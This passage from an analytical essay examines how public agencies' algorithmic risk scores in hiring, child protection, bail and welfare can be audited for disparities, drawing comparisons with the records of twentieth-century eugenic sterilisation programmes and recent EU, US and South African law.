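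The best evidence on what happens when many organisations rely on the same supplier comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022.

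Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But Bommasani and colleagues also checked each position separately, as American guidelines require, and about one in ten failed for Black applicants. Those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The games contained no obvious information about race, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. Most applicants did not state their race, so the figures cover only a minority of them.

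The models also repeatedly recommended rejecting the same people. Among those who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, they found that each applicant would have been recommended for at least one position. Automation contributed to this problem but also made it possible to measure, since nobody could ask a few thousand hiring managers to reassess three million people.

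In response to worries about exclusion, Hedden and Raghavan argue that employers fill the same number of jobs whichever software they use, so sharing a model changes who is left out but not how many. This argument is weaker for flags, because an agency can choose to investigate more people. Even if the number of flags is fixed, sharing a model concentrates them on fewer people. Suppose five agencies each flag 3% of residents. If their models flag people independently, about 14% of residents will be flagged at least once, and almost nobody will be flagged by all five. If the agencies all use the same model and data, the same 3% will be flagged by all five and nobody else will be flagged.

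A mistake in a shared model then affects the same person at every office that uses it. Fred Clark's belief in vasectomy as a treatment affected patients at Stockton but not at Agnews. If the state had built his theory into a shared model, it would have affected patients at Agnews too. However, a system that scores millions of people also gives an auditor enough cases to detect even small gaps, whereas the study of California's Asian-born patients was based on only 85 women.

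### What caseworkers did with a score

Officials in the eugenic period used mental ages from intelligence tests and tick-box forms as well as intuition, and parole boards in Illinois had Burgess's points system. Today's scores still usually go to a person who can ignore them.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *Sociological Science*) studies teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, who meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a trial, the county randomly assigned teams to work with or without a risk score from 1 to 20, much like Allegheny County's. Researchers transcribed 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports, sorted the caseworkers' remarks by theme, and tested whether decisions followed the scores.

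The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report. They were supposed to look at the score only after discussing the case, and some made a game of guessing it. If the score matched their view, they moved on. Scores in the middle of the range did not help, and one caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."

When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They said it relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or missed details in the new report. They were right about the new report, which the tool did not use. But they also assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, when the tool did not use criminal records either.

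Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were high, 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards investigating the family. In other cases, teams dismissed reports that scored 19.

The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions overall, but the sample was too small to rule one out. By a rough calculation they did not make, based on their published estimate, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be between about a sixth and three times the odds at a score of 1. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the county has since updated the tool. Still, the transcripts are better evidence of how people use scores than interviews that rely on memory.

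A larger trial in Larimer County, also in Colorado, found clearer effects. *Better Together?* reports that teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, and that hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children concerned. The teams did not investigate more families or simply pick those with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score led them to discuss other information, such as recent changes in the family. A score can therefore affect caseworkers' decisions even if they rarely reverse a decision because of it.

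### Overriding the score

Some judges ignore scores. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020 that was meant to prompt judges to order a background report on certain defendants. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and eight other officials and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. After years of public criticism, the state had reduced what it showed judges to the words "Additional Information" or "NA". Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but the state's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

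Judges in Virginia responded selectively to risk scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) estimates that strictly following the recommendations would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened sentences for young people. Judges often departed from the scores, perhaps because they saw youth as a reason for mercy. An earlier version adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

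Whether overrides improve decisions depends on what information the official has that the model lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The Larimer trial in child protection, by contrast, estimated that staff with a score did better than the score alone would have done. One likely reason is that the caseworkers had details of the new allegation, which the score left out, and discussed them as a team.

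Officials with the same score can still reach different decisions. At one child abuse hotline, senior staff were far more likely than their colleagues to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other details were alike, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. An auditor can therefore still use some of the variation between officials who share a model. Albright found that Kentucky judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

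An audit of the model alone would miss all of this, just as an audit of Alberta's board would have missed the choices that staff made before and after it met. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 200,000 reports of child maltreatment. Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children who faced the same risk at home. Hotline staff accounted for at most 19% of this disparity, and the investigators who later handled the cases accounted for the rest. Replacing the hotline staff's judgement with a perfectly fair score would have left most of the disparity in place.

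### What slows a decision down

Refusal limited Alberta's sterilisation programme more than any other check, because most patients who had the right to refuse avoided the operation. People flagged by a benefits office seldom have a comparable choice, because they can lose their payments if they refuse to cooperate with a review.

Staff time and staff doubt are the main limits today on how many flags lead to action. In Larimer County, teams investigated about 30% of the reports they reviewed, and every investigation meant sending someone to visit the family. Neither limit applies when a flag triggers the next step automatically. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, although it used fixed rules rather than a risk score. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes how the government combined data matching, automation and private debt collectors to save money. Each extra accusation then cost the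 government very little, so expense no longer limited how many people it accused.

Delays and refusals also help auditors, because they leave a group of people whom officials selected but took no action against, such as the Albertans who never had the sterilisation the board approved. An agency that acts on every flag leaves no such group, though it could partly make up for this by checking a random sample of people the model did not flag.

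Safeguards against the consequences of being flagged can also be unfair. In Alberta, Aboriginal patients were less often allowed to refuse sterilisation than other patients because of their diagnoses. In Kentucky, judges made exceptions to lenient treatment more often when the defendant was Black. An auditor who counts flags should therefore also record who escapes their consequences.

### Who takes the blame

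A recommendation also seems to change what officials are willing to do. Kentucky's bail judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

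Albright thinks judges became more lenient because they would bear only part of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. They may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. Fear of blame can also make judges stricter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision because of the score.

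Shared responsibility makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for unfair targeting. A judge can point to the recommendation, and its designer can reply that the judge was free to ignore it. Alberta's board and the staff who presented patients could have blamed each other similarly. But an automated system can make the effect of each part easier to measure. Kentucky's recommendation had a start date and an exact cut-off, so Albright could compare similar cases on either side. Hatch approved sterilisations in California without a written threshold, so nobody could have run the same test on his decisions.

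### Purpose and harm

The largest difference is the purpose of the systems. Sterilisation officials set out to stop certain people from having children, and the operation was normally permanent. Most modern flags start an inquiry, and the person flagged can dispute the result. If a hotline dismisses a report about a family, the family may never learn that anyone made it.

An inquiry can still do serious damage. Gilman writes that fraud detection systems around the world have led agencies to wrongly accuse thousands of people, and that some lost their jobs, went bankrupt or suffered psychological trauma. The right to dispute a decision is also little use to someone who cannot find out why the agency made it.

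Scores can also contribute to the removal of children from their parents. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, perhaps partly because children in foster care no longer lived with their parents. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

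Failing to flag a child can also be harmful, as the fall in injuries in Larimer County suggests. No child was left in danger because a superintendent in California sent a patient home without an operation. Child protection has a legitimate purpose that eugenic sterilisation lacked, and an auditor has to count both the children it misses and the families it investigates without good reason. Some of the harm is permanent even when a decision is reversed, because a court that returns a child to its parents after two years in foster care cannot restore the time they lost.

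## Who can audit such systems today, with what data and to what effect?

The agency that runs a risk-scoring system can audit it most easily, but has the least reason to publish a bad result. Outsiders are freer to publish but often cannot get the data, particularly on ethnic origin and disability. European law has made it easier to use such data to check for bias, but has postponed most of the duty to carry out those checks until December 2027. In the United States, the federal government has retreated from challenging unequal results where no one can prove intent to discriminate. A court can order changes, but these can take a long time, as a South African case about a welfare grant shows.

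### Missing and destroyed records

California's sterilisation forms had no consistent entry for race, so researchers had to infer it decades later from surnames and birthplaces. Alberta's files did record ethnic origin, but Grekul and colleagues report that the provincial archives destroyed 3,924 of the 4,785 files in 1988. The archives had recommended keeping only a fifth of them the year before, presumably to save on storage, and a records commission had agreed.

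Researchers can still compare women and men across the whole programme, because everyone's name, sex and dates survived, along with the minutes of the board's 398 meetings. Research on ethnic origin or diagnosis depends on the 861 remaining files, which are close to a representative sample and good enough for studying large groups. But only about 50 of them concern Aboriginal patients, little more than one for each year of the programme. The evidence that the Aboriginal share of sterilisations rose over time comes from Timothy Christian, who studied the files in 1974, before the archives destroyed most of them.

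A sample also doesn't help survivors whose own files are gone. A survivor who wanted to know why the board had approved her sterilisation had about a four in five chance of finding that her file no longer existed.

Grekul and colleagues got the records because the province made them available in the survivors' lawsuit. Their report for the case stayed confidential because it contained patients' details, but they later published findings that identified nobody.

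An agency today can do similar damage while keeping all its files on the people it flagged, because nobody can calculate a selection rate if it deletes everyone else's scores.

### Data on ethnicity and disability

To find out whether a score treats disabled people more harshly, an auditor has to know who is disabled. If an agency asks everyone, it creates a list that officials could misuse, but if it doesn't ask, nobody can measure the disparity. Eugenic institutions kept records of diagnosis and origin that helped officials select people for sterilisation, and those records are now the main evidence of whom they selected.

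The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A European auditor can therefore usually compare women with men more easily than one ethnic group with another.

Auditors can get round the restriction by inferring the missing information, as the California researchers did, but this tends to hide part of the disparity. In an invented example, an agency flags 4.8% of a minority of 1,000 people and 3% of the other 9,000. An auditor identifies the minority by surname, missing 200 of its members and wrongly including 270 other people. If these errors are unrelated to who was flagged, the auditor will find rates of about 4.3% and 3.0%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points instead of the true 1.8.

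- apparent rate for the minority = 46.5 / 1,070 = 4.3%
- apparent rate for everyone else = 271.5 / 8,930 = 3.0%
- disparity ratio = 1.43, although the true ratio is 1.6

A national statistics office could do a better audit if it already held people's ethnic origin. The agency would send the office its scores and receive only totals for each group, so caseworkers would never see anyone's origin. This would not work for very small groups, because the totals might identify individuals.

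The EU now also lets companies that supply high-risk systems process special categories of data directly where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, under a new provision of its AI Act reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the supplier must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the special-category data secure, limit its re-use, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The permission also covers other AI systems and organisations that use a system someone else built. The National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the permission narrow.

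Article 4a gives permission to suppliers and users, so it does not help a journalist or charity that wants to test a system from outside. It also does not help when a welfare office never collected the information. Suppliers and users must delete the data, so a later auditor could not repeat the check. Suppliers could reduce this problem by keeping the number of people flagged and not flagged in each group.

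### What European law requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law prohibits, including social scoring and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, both banned since February 2025. The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality, so it does not stop police from mapping "high-risk" streets.

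Most of the systems in earlier sections either count as "high-risk" under the Act or fall outside the Act. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, public bodies will have to assess its effect on people's rights, including who could be harmed and how they could seek redress. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) point out in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the Act encourages agencies to involve the affected groups only "where appropriate".

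None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as welfare and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

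One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that suppliers are supposed to follow. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others. Without a standard, a supplier cannot be sure how much testing for bias is enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time. Ragnedda and Ruiu want lawmakers to use that time to improve the rights assessments.

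Under the GDPR, people can already ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, and the organisation generally may not leave a decision with serious consequences entirely to a computer. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could cover a welfare office whose caseworkers nearly always follow a risk score. But these rights belong to individuals, and a claimant who obtains her own score still cannot tell whether the agency flags women more often than men.

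Discrimination law is better suited to comparing groups, but most of it protects only listed characteristics. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2018 that a computer may sort people into new classes that match none of these characteristics. For example, a model might single out people with irregular earnings and frequent changes of address. The eugenicists' "unfit" was also a new class, based on disability, poverty and sexual conduct. Many laws now protect disability but often leave out the other two.

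### New York's audit law and the federal retreat

New York City has required audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor check each tool every year and publish selection rates and disparity ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require figures on disability, and an employer can comply with it even if the published ratios are very unequal.

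Few employers seem to have complied at first. *Null Compliance*, a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, covered 391 employers' websites in the law's early months and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have had no such tool, or may have decided that its tool did not influence hiring enough to be covered, and an outsider cannot tell which. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

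The federal government has weakened its enforcement of "disparate impact" law, which lets people challenge a practice because of its unequal results without proving that anyone intended them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds. In 2026 the department issued an opinion against the employment guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule.

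People can still bring private employment claims, but they have to pay for the statistical work themselves. Proving intent is even harder, as the women who sued in *Madrigal v. Quilligan* found.

### Who carries out the audit

An auditor needs enough independence to criticise the agency, enough access to test the system, and the freedom to publish, but few have all three.

| Auditor | Independence | Access to data | Power to publish |
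|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own staff | Low | Usually full | The agency decides |
| Researchers the agency hires | Depends on the contract | Whatever the agency supplies | Depends on the contract |
| A regulator or public audit office | Usually high | Can often demand records, within its remit | Usually strong |
| Journalists, campaigners and other outsiders | High | Poor without a leak or a disclosure request | Strong |
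| Experts in a lawsuit | They work for one side | A court can order disclosure | Often limited by confidentiality or a settlement |

An agency can audit its own system honestly but keep the results from the public. The French family benefits agency's internal study, for example, reached the court through the organisations suing the agency. Some regulators can publish their findings but have no power to enforce them. Sweden's social insurance agency rejected its inspectorate's warning and kept using its fraud model until after journalists had published their own findings.

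Commercial secrecy keeps many outsiders from auditing such systems. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Katyal argued that companies' property rights in their software were blocking civil rights claims. Because American legislators seemed reluctant to act, Katyal turned to measures within companies, such as codes of conduct, published impact statements and whistleblower protection.

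Codes of conduct are probably the weakest of these, because the company that writes the code also judges whether it has followed it. The case for whistleblowers is stronger. A nurse's complaint led to the Senate inquiry into immigration detention, although investigators still needed records to establish what had happened.

### A ruling against automated checks in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with almost no income. It now pays 370 rand a month to applicants whose income is no more than 624 rand a month. The social security agency, SASSA, automatically checks applicants against government databases and bank records. The checks use fixed rules, not a risk score, but they raise similar questions about proxies and errors.

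The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system in court. The Institute says 79 grant applicants supported the case with sworn statements. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in favour of the two groups. The judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes two main faults in the checks.

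First, the databases were out of date. People still appeared in unemployment insurance, student aid or tax records after they had stopped working or studying, and SASSA rejected them without finding out why they were listed. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. A 2021 report cited in the case estimated that such checks would wrongly reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The estimate was based on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, so it is weaker evidence than a check of rejected applicants.

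Second, the bank check treated any deposit as income. A loan, a gift or money held for a relative could put someone over the limit. SASSA had called the check a "blunt instrument" in its reports, and the judge used that description against the agency. The rules also barred applicants from giving new evidence when they appealed.

Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the government made applications online-only and cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall to the new digital process. But applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate was 69% in both months (calculated here from the judgment's figures). Most of the fall therefore happened before the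 automated checks, among people who no longer applied. An auditor who looked only at rejections would have missed it, and even one who had the totals could not separate the effect of the online form from that of the lower limit.

Judge Twala declared both automated checks and the online-only rule invalid, and concluded that the government had designed the barriers to save money. He ordered it to allow new evidence on appeal and to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. Nobody had to show that the system treated one ethnic group worse than another, because the constitution gives everyone who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance.

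Twala allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants about their income but did not say what should replace the checks as a way to verify the answers. Gaffley interprets the ruling to mean that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that the state must monitor them.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the applicants' argument that a 33% database error rate and a 99% rejection rate for appeals were a "massive red flag". The rejection rate is less surprising if appeals are decided on the same data as the original applications, but such appeals would offer little protection against errors in that data.

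*South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that lawyers for the state replied that 15 million people were on the system and that having staff handle them would cause "administrative paralysis". The lawyers put the cost of the changes at 93 to 139 billion rand a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose, so most of that is not the cost of accurate checks. Accuracy would still be expensive, because paying the grant to 4.5 million more people would cost about 20 billion rand a year, compared with a grant budget of 33.6 billion in 2024/25. The 20 billion figure is a rough calculation from the judgment's figures, and the estimate of 4.5 million is five years old.

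*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and in August SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month. The case has also delayed a permanent income support policy because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment, so an audit finding that reaches a court can delay reform as well as force it.

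### Should an audit question the goal?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that most audits start too late, after an agency has decided what its system is for. An auditor may then certify that a system treats groups equally when nobody should have built it. They call this "bias laundering", because a political choice about what to predict comes back to the public with an auditor's approval. In August 2026 they proposed a "power test" with four questions:

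- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

An auditor who asks these questions can find faults that a disparity ratio would not show. If Alberta had sterilised women and men of every origin at the same rate, an auditor comparing groups would have found nothing wrong. The test would also cover burdens that agencies shift onto other people, such as the time an applicant spends proving that a deposit was a loan. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the questions to existing rights assessments and purchasing contracts rather than create a new regulator.

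The main practical objection to asking "who benefits?" is that an agency can answer with several pages of reassuring prose, and no auditor can say whether it has passed. Auditors can finish a count and get a definite answer. California's state auditor could check prisoners' consent forms for missing signatures, but would have found it much harder to assess whether the prison health service had legitimate aims. Narrow audits are also easier to write into law, and New York City has done so.

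New York's experience weakens this argument, because employers can avoid even a simple calculation if they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An auditor can also measure parts of the power test by counting how many people appeal, how many succeed and how long a correction takes. In South Africa, the appeal rejection rate is one of the applicants' main pieces of evidence.

Whether a system's purpose is acceptable depends on who is asked and cannot be settled by counting. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices approved of Virginia's aims in 1927, and Ezra Gosney's foundation would have approved of California's. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before an agency uses it. In Virginia, that would have meant asking women such as Carrie Buck and Willie Mallory whether the state should have a sterilisation law at all.
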